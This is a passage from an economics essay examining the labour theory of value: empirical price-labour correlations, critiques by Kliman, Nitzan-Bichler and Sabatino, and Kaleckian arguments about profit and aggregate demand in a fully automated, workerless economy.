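Prices match labour content only if rates of profit differ in a particular way. Of the two industries described earlier, one has 60 of constant capital and 40 of wages, and the other has 90 and 10. Their workers again produce surplus value equal to their wages, so the labour contents correspond to 140 and 110. The table keeps costs and total profit fixed and varies each industry's share of the profit.

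| Rate of profit, first industry | Rate of profit, second industry | Price ÷ labour content, first industry | Price ÷ labour content, second industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.79 | 1.27 |

Prices match labour content only if industries that use more labour relative to capital earn higher profit rates. If those industries earn lower rates, prices are even further from labour content than when all rates are equal, so a wide spread of profit rates is not enough by itself. Fröhlich (2009), in *Labour values, prices of production and market prices in the German economy*, found some of the required pattern in German data, where industries with more capital per worker seem to earn lower rates.

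Wright admires the 2022 book but thinks it hides the transformation problem rather than solving it. He asks whether the theory would be less true if rates of profit became more equal, since the link between prices and labour content would then weaken. Farjoun and Machover could accept this, because their theory describes approximate regularities. But they would still have to explain why the movement of capital out of less profitable industries does not eliminate the pattern.

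### Large baskets

Even if the price rates of single goods differ widely, large mixtures of goods should have similar ones, because high and low rates cancel out. Suppose price rates average €60 per hour of labour, with a standard deviation of €10. For baskets of 100 different goods that each contain an hour of labour, the standard deviation falls to €1, so most baskets would have a price rate between €58 and €62. For baskets of 10,000 goods, the standard deviation is 10 cents.

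The goods must be varied enough for their price rates to be independent. A basket of 100 computer programs could still have a very high price relative to the labour it contains. Machover compares a suitable basket to the one statisticians use to measure inflation. A worker who earns €30 an hour can spend it on a mixture of goods containing about half an hour of other people's work, though any single €30 purchase may contain more or less.

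This argument would also work for weight. Large, varied baskets of goods would have nearly the same price per kilogram, even though gold and potatoes do not, but the baskets would have to be enormous because that price differs so much between goods. Labour's advantage is therefore that price per hour of labour varies much less from one good to another, which brings us back to wages and the bell curve.

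Shalizi objects that water or electricity would do as well as labour, because every good requires them too. Wright similarly complains that Farjoun, Machover and Zachariah chose labour mainly because it interests them. A better reason for choosing labour follows from the derivation. Firms usually have to recover the cost of any input, but this limits prices much more when the input is a large part of the cost. If wages are half of the price, the formula limits the standard deviation to 17 per cent of the average price rate. If electricity along the whole supply chain is 4 per cent of the price, the limit is 32 per cent. The bell curve is also not credible for such a minor input, since smelting aluminium takes far more electricity per euro of output than cutting hair does. Labour's advantage therefore depends on wages being a large part of the price.

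### Wright's simulation

Wright's reason for prices to follow labour time is different because it doesn't depend on wages. He simulated a simple commodity economy on a computer, where people work for themselves and trade their products for money. Nobody employs anyone else or earns a profit on capital.

Suppose a pair of shoes takes four hours to make and a basket of bread takes one. If the shoes sell for six baskets, a shoemaker earns one and a half baskets an hour and a baker only one. Some bakers therefore start making shoes, which increases the supply and lowers the price until a pair sells for about four baskets. In an email exchange about the simulation, Wright (2003) reported that a division of labour and a rate of exchange between money and labour time both emerge without a planner. People move from one trade to another in response to differences between price and labour content.

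In the mathematical model of Wright's later paper, *Convergence to natural prices in simple production*, prices also settle in proportion to labour content if production methods and the pattern of demand stay the same. This supports Smith's rule for beaver and deer, and explains how traders could follow it without knowing how long goods take to make.

The result does not carry over easily to capitalism, where owners move capital in search of profit rather than their own labour in search of income. Red Sails' *Ian Paul Wright* quotes Wright's later conclusion that labour cost is not the only regulator of prices outside simple commodity production. Wright also simulates an economy with employers in a chapter of Cottrell and Cockshott's book, but he assumes the link with labour. Each firm draws a random amount of revenue from the market once for every person who works in it, so a factory full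 of robots would earn no more than a firm whose owner worked alone. The simulation therefore cannot show whether robots would bring in revenue.

### What automation does to the argument

Falling labour content doesn't by itself weaken the argument. Farjoun and Machover calculate that the labour content of a representative basket of American goods fell by about half between 1949 and 1977, or about 2.4 per cent a year. If an hour's wage buys twice as many goods when labour content halves, wages remain the same share of the price and limit prices as much as before.

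The argument weakens when the wage share falls. At a wage of €30 an hour, the formulas give:

| Wage share | Average price rate | Highest standard deviation | As % of average price rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | €33 | €1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | €60 | €10 | 17% |
| 0.1 | €300 | €90 | 30% |
| 0.01 | €3,000 | €990 | 33% |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

When wages are a tenth of income, an average good sells for ten times the wages paid along its supply chain, so its price could fall a long way and still cover them. When wages are a hundredth, the lower limit is almost zero, and the formula assumes little more than that prices are positive. Even the figures of 30 and 33 per cent are probably too low, because they still depend on the bell curve. In a highly automated economy, some goods might take a few seconds of human work while services such as nursing would take hours, so their price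 rates would differ enormously.

In Steedman's economy, the link between prices and labour content also weakens as labour disappears, without a bell curve, although the model assumes a uniform rate of profit. A unit of software and a unit of hardware have the same labour content, however much labour the software industry uses. Hardware costs 1.45 times as much as software when that industry uses one unit of labour, and 2.56 times as much when it uses a tenth of a unit. The ratio approaches 2.80 as labour disappears.

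Without labour, every price rate is a price divided by zero. Wright reports that Farjoun, Machover and Zachariah consider total automation incompatible with capitalism. They also predict that the world economy cannot grow by more than about 4 per cent a year, a limit they get by adding the growth of the workforce to the growth of productivity. An economy of robots that build more robots, like von Neumann's, has no workforce to limit its growth this way, and its owners could still trade at positive prices. The theory cannot predict those prices, but they would not refute it, because it concerns economies in which people work.

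Zachariah (2007), writing on the email list where Cockshott and Levy discussed a fully automated economy, suggested that prices in such an economy would follow some other quantity as they now follow labour. He expected this to happen if every good requires that quantity, its scarcity limits production, and the economy is reasonably efficient.

Electricity might play this role if it were the only thing in short supply. Suppose robots need 10 kilowatt-hours to make a chair and 30 to make a table, including the electricity used to produce the materials and the robots. A table would sell for about three times as much as a chair, because otherwise robot owners would switch their electricity to whichever paid better, much as Wright's bakers take up shoemaking.

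But an automated economy could easily run short of several things at once. If electricity costs €0.20 a kilowatt-hour, and the chair also needs €1 of scarce timber and the table €8, the chair's price is €3 and the table's is €14. The table now costs nearly five times as much as the chair, and the electricity used to make each no longer explains the difference in price.

Zachariah's suggestion also gives no answer if machines can copy everything that production requires. In Steedman's workerless economy every good requires both software and hardware, but prices follow neither. A unit of hardware takes one unit of software to produce, directly and indirectly, so if prices followed software content, hardware and software would cost the same. If prices followed hardware content, hardware would cost four times as much as software. The actual price ratio of hardware to software is 2.80, which depends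 on both inputs and on the rate of profit.

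## How closely prices follow labour time in the data

Farjoun and Machover predicted how much price rates would vary, but testing this requires knowing the labour content of real goods, which no firm records. Economists estimate it from input-output tables, in which national statistical offices record what each industry buys from every other industry and how much it pays in wages.

### From sales to hours of work

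An economy with two industries is enough to show the method (figures in millions of euros):

| | Farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of farm goods | 20 | 20 |
| Purchases of manufactures | 30 | 80 |
| Wages | 40 | 40 |
| Profit | 10 | 60 |
| Sales | 100 | 200 |

Let f be the wages behind each euro of farm output, counting the whole supply chain, and m the same for manufactures. For each euro of sales, farming pays 40 cents in wages and spends 20 cents on farm goods and 30 cents on manufactures, so

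f = 0.4 + 0.2f + 0.3m

m = 0.2 + 0.1f + 0.4m

and f = 0.67 and m = 0.44. These are the equations for labour content again, with a euro's worth of each good as the unit. Farming's output therefore contains €66.7 million of wages and manufacturing's €88.9 million. If every worker earns €20 an hour, that is 3.3 million and 4.4 million hours. Farm goods sell for €30 per hour of labour and manufactures for €45.

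If prices followed labour time exactly, these two price rates would be equal, and the total sales of €300 million would split into €129 million for farming and €171 million for manufacturing. Marxists call such figures direct prices. Researchers repeat the calculation for dozens of industries. Some report the average gap between actual sales and direct prices, while others report the correlation between sales and labour content, or its square, R², which is the share of the variation in sales that labour content accounts for.

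### Results since the 1980s

Shaikh and his collaborators in New York began the modern tests with American data. In *Testing the Labour Theory of Value* (2010), Cockshott, Bichler and Nitzan disagree about what such tests prove, but Cockshott reports that labour content predicted American prices with an average error of about 9 per cent.

Cockshott, Cottrell and Michaelson studied British data for 1984. *Value's Law, Value's Metric* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1994) reports an R² of 0.976 between prices and labour time across 100 industries, with wage bills standing in for labour. Using a survey of earnings to convert each industry's wages into hours lowered R² only to 0.964. Cockshott and colleagues later quoted correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, but these are apparently the R² values rounded. The correlations would be about 0.99 and 0.98. These results exclude the oil industry, and including it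 lowers the R² for wage bills to 0.955.

Işıkara and Mokre made the widest comparisons. In *Price-Value Deviations and the Labor Theory of Value* (2020), they found small and stable gaps between prices and labour values in 42 countries over 15 years. Their book *Marx's Theory of Value at the Frontiers* (2026) uses a database of 44 countries and 159 industries, and Tonak reports its average gaps in *A Timely Book on Urgent Questions*. The table compares these averages with the results Cockshott gives in *Profit rates* (2023) for Britain and for China, the latter taken from a study by Han Cheng and Minqi Li.

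| Data | Gap between market prices and direct prices | Gap between market prices and prices of production |
|---|---|---|
| 44 countries, 1995–2020 (Işıkara and Mokre) | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| Britain, 2015 (Cockshott) | 18.7% | 44.5% |
| China, 1990–2012 (Cheng and Li) | 16.8% | 8.6% |

The evidence does not settle whether labour content or prices of production predict market prices better. In the 44 countries the two predictions differ by only 2.9 per cent on average, so they do almost equally well. In Britain labour content does much better, and in China much worse. Part of the difference may come from method, since Cockshott estimated each industry's whole stock of machinery and buildings, which input-output tables leave out. He also suspects the two studies treat taxes differently.

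The long international series also needs some caution, because the database records figures directly only up to 2011 and algorithms supply part of the detail by industry (Mokre 2024, *Ground Rent in the Labor Theory of Value*).

### Prices compared with prices

The political economists Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler object that these studies never observe labour time. Researchers infer hours from wage bills, assume that wages and profits divide in the same ratio everywhere, and then compare the result with sales. They argue that this correlates prices with prices, so a good fit is unsurprising.

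The objection does not apply to every study. Swedish tables record labour in person-years, and Zachariah found the same strong link between prices and labour time in Sweden in 2006. The British results barely changed after the conversion to hours. Cockshott and colleagues answer the rest of the objection with a proof that the prices in a table do not affect the labour estimates.

The two-industry economy shows why. Suppose the price of farm goods doubles, while the physical quantities and wages stay the same. Farming now sells €200 million, of which it spends €40 million on farm goods, €30 million on manufactures and €40 million on wages. Manufacturing spends €40 million on farm goods instead of €20 million. The equations become

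f = 0.2 + 0.2f + 0.15m

m = 0.2 + 0.2f + 0.4m

and give f = 0.33 and m = 0.44. Each euro of farm goods contains half as much labour as before, but there are twice as many euros, so farming's output still contains €66.7 million of wages. The price rate of farm goods rises from €30 to €60 per hour, while manufactures stay at €45. The method can therefore show prices moving away from labour content, which would be impossible if it only compared prices with themselves.

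Cockshott, Cottrell and Valle Baeza (2010), in *Defence of empirical evidence, reply to Shimshon Bichler and Jonathan Nitzan*, set out the same proof and note that it assumes one wage for all industries. The proof also assumes that each industry makes one product. Cockshott and Cottrell conceded in 2005 that real industries combine many products, and that market prices determine how much each product counts. A table with a single chemical industry treats €1,000 of fertiliser as containing the same labour as €1,000 of patented drugs. This makes the estimates less accurate but does not guarantee a good fit.

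### Large industries

Andrew Kliman raised a more damaging objection in 2002, using American data from 1977 to 1997. Large industries employ many people and sell a lot, so total sales and total labour would be correlated across industries even if the price of a good had little to do with its labour content. Nitzan and Bichler write that the correlation usually drops sharply once researchers allow for size.

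Cockshott and colleagues reply that critics have to say what "size" means. Farming is Britain's largest industry by area and water supply the largest by weight, but neither has correspondingly large sales or employment. Counting units of output does not help, because nobody can say whether the unit of the weapons industry is a bullet, a tank or an atom bomb. This is a good answer to the claim that some third quantity causes both sales and employment, but it does not make the correlation of totals informative.

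In *Humbug Labor Values* (March 2026), Sabatino showed that Shaikh's method produces high correlations from many kinds of random data, including an input-output table whose numbers spelled "HUMBUG". She traces this to the accounting identities behind the tables. Apart from taxes and imports, each euro of sales ends up as wages or profits somewhere along the supply chain. In the two-industry economy, a euro of farm goods consists of 67 cents of wages and 33 cents of profit. An industry's estimated labour is therefore its sales multiplied by the wage share of its supply chain. Sales can differ a thousandfold between industries, but the wage share cannot exceed 100 per cent and is seldom near zero, so sales and estimated labour are correlated in almost any data.

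A high correlation can hide large differences in prices. Suppose that about two-thirds of industries contain between 0.3 and 3.3 times as much labour as the typical industry, and that every price starts out exactly proportional to labour content. If a random half of the prices then double and the rest halve, some goods sell for four times as much per hour of labour as others, but the correlation between the logarithms of sales and labour is still about 0.87. In Cockshott's British figures for 2015, prices of production differed from market prices by 44.5 per cent on average but had a correlation of 0.945 with them.

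Fix (2026), in *‘Testing’ the Labor Theory of Value with Metaphysical Alchemy*, concludes that Shaikh's method measures features of the distribution of income, which Shaikh then presents as support for Marx. This seems right about the correlations, but less so about the average gaps. A gap of 14 per cent is an empirical finding, because the wage shares of different supply chains could have varied much more. Moraitis and Basu (2026), in *Deciphering the Drivers of Price-Labor Value Vector Proximity in Empirical Studies*, studied Sabatino's artificial tables and found that the gap is smaller when labour per euro of output, counted across the whole supply chain, varies less between industries. This variation depends on differences in direct labour and on how heavily industries buy from one another. If industries buy similar mixtures of inputs, much of their labour comes from the same suppliers,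 so differences in their own workforces matter less.

### Kilos, tonnes and unit prices

Comparing the price of one unit of each good with its labour content doesn't solve the problem of size, because the correlation depends on the units chosen. Suppose a kilo of flour sells for €2 and contains 3 minutes of labour, a litre of oil sells for €3 and contains 2 minutes, and a packet of coffee sells for €4 and contains 1 minute. The correlation between price and labour is −1. If we measure flour by the tonne, it sells for €2,000 and contains 3,000 minutes, and the correlation becomes almost exactly +1. The economists Emilio Díaz and Rubén Osuna argued that this arbitrary choice of units undermines price-value correlations in general.

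Flour sells for €40 per hour of labour, oil for €90 and coffee for €240, whatever the size of the packet. Measuring how much these price rates vary therefore avoids the problems of both size and units.

Another approach is to follow the same industries over time, so that lasting differences in size drop out. Vaona (2014), in *A Panel Data Approach to Price-Value Correlations*, did this for ten OECD countries and found no support for "Ricardo's 93% theory of value", named after Ricardo's estimate of how little wages affect relative prices. But Vaona tested whether sales are exactly proportional to labour content, so a theory that is roughly right, with gaps of 14 per cent, would also fail.

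### Electricity, oil and steel

If industry size explained the whole result, any widely used input would predict prices about as well as labour does. Cockshott and Cottrell tested this with the British tables by calculating how much electricity, oil, and iron and steel each industry's output contained, directly and through its inputs. The last column of the table shows how much the content of a pound's worth of output varies between industries, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

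| Input | R² with sales | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.955 | 0.19 |
| Electricity | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Oil | 0.64 | 2.16 |
| Iron and steel | 0.33 | 1.48 |

Electricity and steel added nothing to the prediction of prices once labour was included, but oil raised R² from 0.976 to 0.984. *Labour Time versus Alternative Value Bases* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1997) concludes from these results that labour's high correlation with prices is not a statistical artefact.

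They are right that size alone does not produce such a close fit. But labour's advantage again comes from wages being a large part of every price. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of the average price and profits 40 per cent. A coefficient of variation of 0.19 for wages then implies one of 0.28 for profits, because whatever is not wages is profit. Profit would fit prices much more closely than electricity, oil or steel do, but this would not show that profit is the source of prices.

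Soklis (2014), in *Commodities' Commodity Content and Prices*, repeated the test for France with three changes. He tried every product in the tables as a base, not just three. He counted the goods that workers consume, as in the earlier oil and corn example. He also used a measure that does not depend on units. It is 0 per cent when all price rates are equal and 100 per cent when they differ as much as possible.

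| Base | France, 1995 | France, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 65.6% | 31.7% |
| Construction work | 30.1% | 20.6% |
| Other business services | 62.0% | 26.7% |
| Average of all products | 66.2% | 34.1% |

Values measured in nine products fitted market prices better than labour values did in 1995, and values measured in 14 products did in 2005. Only construction and other business services gave a better fit than labour in both years. Soklis concludes only that the data give no reason to prefer labour over the other bases. Two features of the test probably help the other bases. The test counts what workers consume, so a good that takes more labour also takes more of whatever workers buy, which brings labour into every base. The measure also gives a tiny industry as much weight as a huge one, so a few extreme price rates can dominate the result.

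### Industries with several products

Standard input-output tables assign each industry one product, but a sheep farm produces both wool and mutton. *Labour versus Alternative Value Bases in Actual Joint Production Systems* (Soklis, 2015) uses tables that record every product of every industry. In Japan in 2000, the gap between market prices and labour content was 44.2 per cent on his measure. Seven of the 24 products came closer to market prices than labour did when used in its place as the measure of value. Construction again came closest, with a gap of 21.0 per cent.

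In Finland in 2004 the comparison could not be made, because recycled raw materials had a negative labour content. Two sheep farms show how this can happen. Suppose that an hour of work on one farm yields two units of wool and one of mutton, after replacing inputs, and an hour on the other yields three of each but requires much more capital. If a unit of wool contains x hours and a unit of mutton y hours, then

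2x + y = 1 and 3x + 3y = 1

so x is two-thirds of an hour and y is minus one-third. No amount of work can be negative, so labour content has no sensible meaning here. Soklis notes that some joint products in the tables exist only because of how statisticians classify industries. The Finnish result is therefore a warning about the method more than a discovery about Finnish recycling.

### Oil, ore and real estate

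Cockshott and Cottrell left oil out of their main results because its price was far above the price predicted from its labour content. They attribute this to differential rent, because North Sea oil took less labour to extract than oil from the most expensive fields in use.

Mokre looked for the same effect across 44 countries by testing whether the gap between market prices and prices of production was larger in industries that use more land or extract more minerals. Coal, oil and metal ores sold above their prices of production, as did the products of cropland and forests. Gas showed the opposite pattern, while pasture and minerals such as stone showed no clear effect. Mokre estimates that rent explains 45 per cent of the cases where extractive industries sell above their prices of production. Across all industries, however, land and minerals explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation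 in the gap.

Mokre takes the results to confirm that rent comes out of the profits of other industries. But his method scales prices so that the totals match within each country. If mining prices are above their predicted level, other prices must therefore be below theirs on average, whatever the source of the rent.

Mokre also removes real estate, finance and insurance before comparing prices, as many such studies do. This makes the fit look better than it would for the whole economy, because much of the income in real estate is rent. Soklis keeps real estate in his French data, where in 2005 a euro spent on education bought about six times as much labour, weighted by wages, as a euro spent on real estate services. The average gaps between prices and labour time in most studies therefore describe the industries where labour matters most, and leave out much of the income from assets that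 nobody made.

### Profit rates and capital intensity

Cockshott finds that British industries with more capital relative to wages earned lower rates of profit in 2015, a pattern that keeps prices close to labour content. The correlation was −0.35. He cites similar results for the United States and sees them as a reason to abandon Marx's assumption that competition equalises profit rates. For Britain as a whole, the correlation over time was stronger, at −0.61 between 1855 and 1910.

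With a correlation of −0.35, the ratio of capital to wages accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in profit rates between industries. Measurement error may also explain part of the correlation. If Cockshott's estimate of an industry's capital is too high, its rate of profit looks too low and its ratio of capital to wages too high, which produces a negative correlation even if none exists. Some capital-intensive industries, such as water and electricity networks, may also have lower profit rates because governments regulate their prices or because investors consider them safe.

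These results do not show that an industry without workers would earn nothing. The pattern comes from industries that all pay wages, and the differences among them are mostly unrelated to capital intensity. Marx expected cheaper machines to slow the fall in the rate of profit, and Cockshott's account of Victorian shipping gives an example. Iron ships became about 40 per cent cheaper between the late 1860s and the early 1890s, so an owner could replace an old ship with a larger one at little extra cost.

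### What the data imply without workers

A close fit between prices and labour content shows that wages make up a similar share of the price in most supply chains. Steedman could accept this without changing his position, because his equations predict prices of production, which are almost the same as direct prices in the 44-country data. The fit also does not show where profit comes from, since it would be just as close if profit were a payment for waiting or a mark-up on wages.

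Automation would weaken the fit if it affected industries unevenly. Suppose manufacturing in the two-industry economy replaced all its workers and prices did not change. Manufactures would still contain labour because their makers buy farm goods, but the wages they contain would fall from €88.9 million to €17.8 million. The price per hour of labour would rise from €30 to €37.50 for farm goods and from €45 to €225 for manufactures. Işıkara and Mokre found that the gaps were stable from 2000 to 2017, so nothing like this had happened on a large scale by then. If AI replaced workers mainly in some industries, future tables should show the gaps growing.

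If nobody worked in any industry, there would be no correlation to calculate, and the existing data are far from that case. Cockshott observes that no economy divides income between wages and profits 90 to 10. The studies therefore cover only economies in which labour is a large part of costs, and we cannot infer from them what prices or profits would be when it is not.

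## Who buys the output when nobody earns wages?

An economy without workers could produce a physical surplus and still earn its owners no profit if nobody bought the goods. Milanovic gave this as the neoclassical reason for expecting a rate of profit near zero in a fully automated economy.

A firm gains when it replaces workers with cheaper machines, because most of its customers work for other firms. But other firms lose the sales that those workers' wages would have paid for. If every firm automates fully, nobody has wages to spend and the goods go unsold. Milanovic adds that owners who expected no return would stop investing.

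### Why firms would automate anyway

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why firms might do this even if they all foresaw the result. Suppose ten equal firms share an industry's sales. A worker costs €100 and AI does the same task for €40. Workers spend €80 of every €100 on the industry's goods, and those who lose their jobs find no other income. A firm that replaces one worker saves €60. The industry loses €80 of sales, but the firm loses only a tenth of that, €8, so it gains €52. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves €60 but loses €80 of sales, and so ends up €20 worse off.

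Automating is profitable for each firm whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last. A monopolist would bear the whole €80, so it would keep the worker. In the model, competition therefore makes the problem worse.

The result depends on what happens to the money that no longer goes to workers. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. Even if they spent all of the €60 they save on each €100 wage, they could not make up for the €80 of lost sales. But the whole €100 is still income, because the other €40 goes to the suppliers of AI, whose spending the model also leaves out.

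The model also includes a fixed amount of spending from outside the industry or from owners. If firms automate every task and displaced workers have no income, this spending is their only source of sales, and they make a profit if it exceeds their costs. The model shows how competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them. It cannot show whether a workerless economy would make a profit, because that depends on spending the model simply assumes.

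### Kalecki's identity

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out how profit depends on spending in a whole economy. Kalecki (1971), in *The Determinants of Profits*, starts with a country that has no foreign trade and a government too small to matter. The value of a year's output equals what people earn from it and also what they spend on it, so

profits + wages = investment + owners' consumption + workers' consumption

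Profits here include rent, interest and the money set aside to replace worn-out machines. If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, and

profits = investment + owners' consumption

Suppose wages are 60, investment is 25 and owners consume 15. Output is 100 and profit is 40. If firms replace all their workers and the owners still spend 40 on investment and consumption, sales fall by 60, but so do wage costs, and profit is still 40. The demand argument treats wages as a source of sales but leaves out that they are also a cost. One firm's wage costs can differ greatly from its sales to workers, but for all firms together the two are equal as long as workers spend what they earn.

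An identity is true by definition, so it doesn't prove that owners would have an income. Kalecki also claimed that owners' spending determines their profits, because they can decide to consume or invest more, but "they cannot decide to earn more". If one owner builds a factory with savings or a bank loan, the money becomes income for other owners, so the spending can come before the profit.

In Steedman's workerless economy, total profit is 1 if the owners buy the one unit of net output. The owners of the software and hardware industries spend their profits of 0.759 on the consumer good, which gives the consumer-good industry the 0.759 it needs to replace its own software and hardware. The owners of that industry buy the remaining 0.241. If owners together bought only 0.6 units, the other 0.4 would stay in warehouses. Firms would probably produce less in the next period, and profit would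 fall to 0.6.

Kalecki's fuller version adds foreign trade and government. An export surplus and a government deficit both raise profits, and workers' savings reduce them. Workers therefore add to total profit only when they spend more than they earn, for example by borrowing. One reader of Milanovic's essay used Kalecki's result to argue against him that, after an initial slump, the economy could stabilize with owners as its only customers.

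### Coal for more coal

Owners might not want to consume everything their machines could make, but they could invest the rest. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued around 1900 that this would create enough demand. In a passage quoted in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), he imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one. If the owners preferred to save, industry could turn coal and iron into more coal and iron until the deposits ran out.

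Suppose the coal and iron industries each use up 50 tonnes of coal and 50 of iron a year to produce 120 tonnes of their own product. Both products sell for €100 a tonne, so each industry spends €10,000 and sells its output for €12,000. If both expand by 20 per cent, each buys 60 tonnes of coal and 60 of iron for the next year, and all the output is sold. Total profit is €4,000, which equals the value of the extra coal and iron, and households have consumed nothing. Von Neumann's economy grows in the same way.

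Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), asked for whose sake the owners would produce all these machines, and called the process a "merry-go-round in thin air" that served no purpose. Her own view, as Kalecki summarises it, was that capitalism can grow only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants and colonies. Bukharin objected that coal and iron normally end up in consumer goods, and that with so few workers to buy them, there would be far more of these goods than the owners could consume. If the coal and iron never became consumer goods, he thought, producing them would have no more economic meaning than spitting at the ceiling all day.

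These are good reasons to think such an economy absurd, but they don't show that it would be unprofitable. Kalecki agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky on this point. Capitalist firms produce for profit, so making steel to make more steel is as sensible for them as baking bread if it is profitable. He thought Luxemburg was wrong to imagine that owners decide on investment together. Each owner can invest without knowing what the whole process is for, as long as the next machine will probably be profitable.

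According to Kalecki, Tugan-Baranovsky wrongly assumed that owners would invest enough to buy the whole output because they could. If the coal and iron owners decided to expand by only 10 per cent, each industry would buy 55 tonnes of each good. Ten tonnes of each would remain unsold, and the profit from sales would halve. The owners would then have a reason to expand even less the following year.

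Kalecki gave a similar example of an economy with workers. Each year, owners invest 7 per cent of their capital, 3 per cent to replace what wears out and 4 per cent to expand. If they decide to invest only 6 per cent, investment falls by a seventh, and so do profits and wages. Firms then cannot sell all they can make, and owners no longer want to invest even 6 per cent. The economy may stop growing unless something, such as a stream of inventions, gives owners new reasons to invest.

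Steady growth is therefore possible but unstable, with or without workers. Automation raises the amount owners must spend for all the output to be sold. When wages are 60 out of 100, owners need to buy only 40. Without workers, they need to buy all 100. Kalecki estimated from American data for 1929–40 that owners consumed between a quarter and about 30 per cent of any extra profit. At that rate they would consume only 15 to 18 of the extra 60 and would have to invest the other 42 to 45 every year. This seems to me the part of the demand argument that still holds given Kalecki's identity. The need for so much investment threatens full use of the machines more than it threatens profit.

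### When owners save too much

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the danger with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines replace all the workers, the island can sell only 200 fish and coconuts a day, though the machines could produce 10,000.

Imas's numerical example starts with a GDP of 100, of which workers receive 60 per cent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra euro they earn and owners spend 20 cents, which averages 62 cents when weighted by their shares of income. Another 38 of spending does not depend on income, so GDP is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, and the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the spending that does not depend on income, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. GDP falls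 to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

The owners' income still rises, from 40 to about 50, because they now receive 95 per cent of the smaller total. With no workers at all, GDP would be 50 and the owners would receive all of it. This assumes that the 40 of spending continues when most people have no wages. If only half of it continued, GDP in the workerless economy would be 25, and the owners would be worse off than before.

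This version leaves out investment. Normally, interest rates could fall until firms wanted to borrow the savings to buy new machines, but central banks cannot push rates far below zero. When Imas includes investment, owners would have to invest more than half of GDP to keep it at 100, compared with 15 per cent before. GDP falls to about 37 instead.

Imas doubts that an economy would shrink in this way, because automation would probably be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would intervene. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there would be no such problem, because rapid progress in AI would create goods so attractive that people would spend their money on them. In Imas's example without workers, spending that does not depend on income would have to rise from 38 to 80 to keep GDP at 100. That is a lot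 to expect from people who already save most of what they earn, but nobody can know how much they would pay for something like a longer life.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the transition to an automated economy. It assumes that workers spend all their wages, wages adjust slowly, and owners like having wealth for its own sake. When AI lets firms automate more tasks, income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it. If the central bank does not react, sales fall, firms invest less and output drops, although productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom, led at first by investment.

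Two things could prevent the boom. Real wages have to fall at first to keep people employed, which requires prices to rise because money wages adjust slowly. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may be below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, which lower firms' costs and support workers' spending. They think policy may determine whether a slump or a boom follows, and do not predict a slump.

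Their model contains Kalecki's identity, since output that does not go to wages must equal owners' consumption plus investment. If every task were automated, owners would receive the whole output, and there would be no jobs to subsidise. Sales would then depend on how owners satisfied their taste for wealth. If they bought machines, as Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, the output would sell. If they all tried to hold more money or bonds instead, sales and profits would fall.

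### Giving other people the money

Suppose a workerless economy can produce a net output of 100, but its owners spend only 60 a year on consumption and new machines, whatever their income. People without property spend all the money they get. There are several ways to sell the other 40:

| | Output sold | Owners' income after tax | Other people's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 | 60 | 0 |
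| Transfers paid for by government borrowing | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Transfers paid for by a tax on profits | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Public fund owns 40% of shares and pays out its dividends | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| People without other property own 40% of shares | 100 | 60 | 40 |

With borrowing, incomes add up to 140 because the government pays out 40 that it has borrowed from the owners. Kalecki described the same arrangement for armaments, where owners lend the government the money to buy goods they could not otherwise sell. Borrowing raises profits the most, but after ten years the government would owe the owners four years' output, even without interest.

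A tax on profits leaves the owners as a group no worse off than they would be without any remedy, because the 40 they pay in tax comes back to them as sales. They would lose if they cut their own spending when their taxes rose. Each owner would still prefer that only the others paid, so they might resist the tax anyway.

With transfers, profit above 60 still depends on customers who are not owners. These customers do not work, so that profit depends on the government giving them money. The first 60 does not depend on them.

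Imas prefers a public fund like Alaska's, which would give everyone a stake in the income from capital. If the fund owned all the shares, there would be no private profit. Kalecki thought a socialist economy could sell its whole output by lowering prices relative to costs. Without wages, lower prices would help only people who already had money, so the state would also have to pay a dividend or give goods away. If people held the shares directly, customers would also be owners, and profit would depend on how widely ownership was spread.

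Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge such policies by whether they stop firms from automating too much. In their model, a basic income or a tax on profits leaves automation unchanged, and giving workers shares reduces it only partly. A tax on each automated task can remove the excess. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be €72, the sales the other nine firms lose when one firm automates, and no firm would then replace its worker. The tax could keep people in work for longer, but it would not give anyone money to spend in an economy where nobody works.

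## Wages, interest and rent in growth models of full automation

If the owners of a workerless economy do buy all of its output, its income must still be divided between the owners of machines, land and firms. Growth models mostly avoid the problem of lost demand by assuming that whatever people do not consume becomes new machines. Each unit of an input then earns what one more unit would add to output. Labour earns a wage for the same reason that land earns rent, because it is useful and scarce. These models treat labour like any other input, so machines can earn an income even when nobody works.

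### Interest, rent and pure profit

Profit in the everyday sense consists of rent, interest and pure profit. Interest here means what the capital, including the owner's own money, could have earned elsewhere. Pure profit is what remains after rent and interest. Of the imaginary robot firm's €4 million profit, €1 million was rent. If the €20 million of capital could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, €2 million was interest and the remaining €1 million was pure profit.

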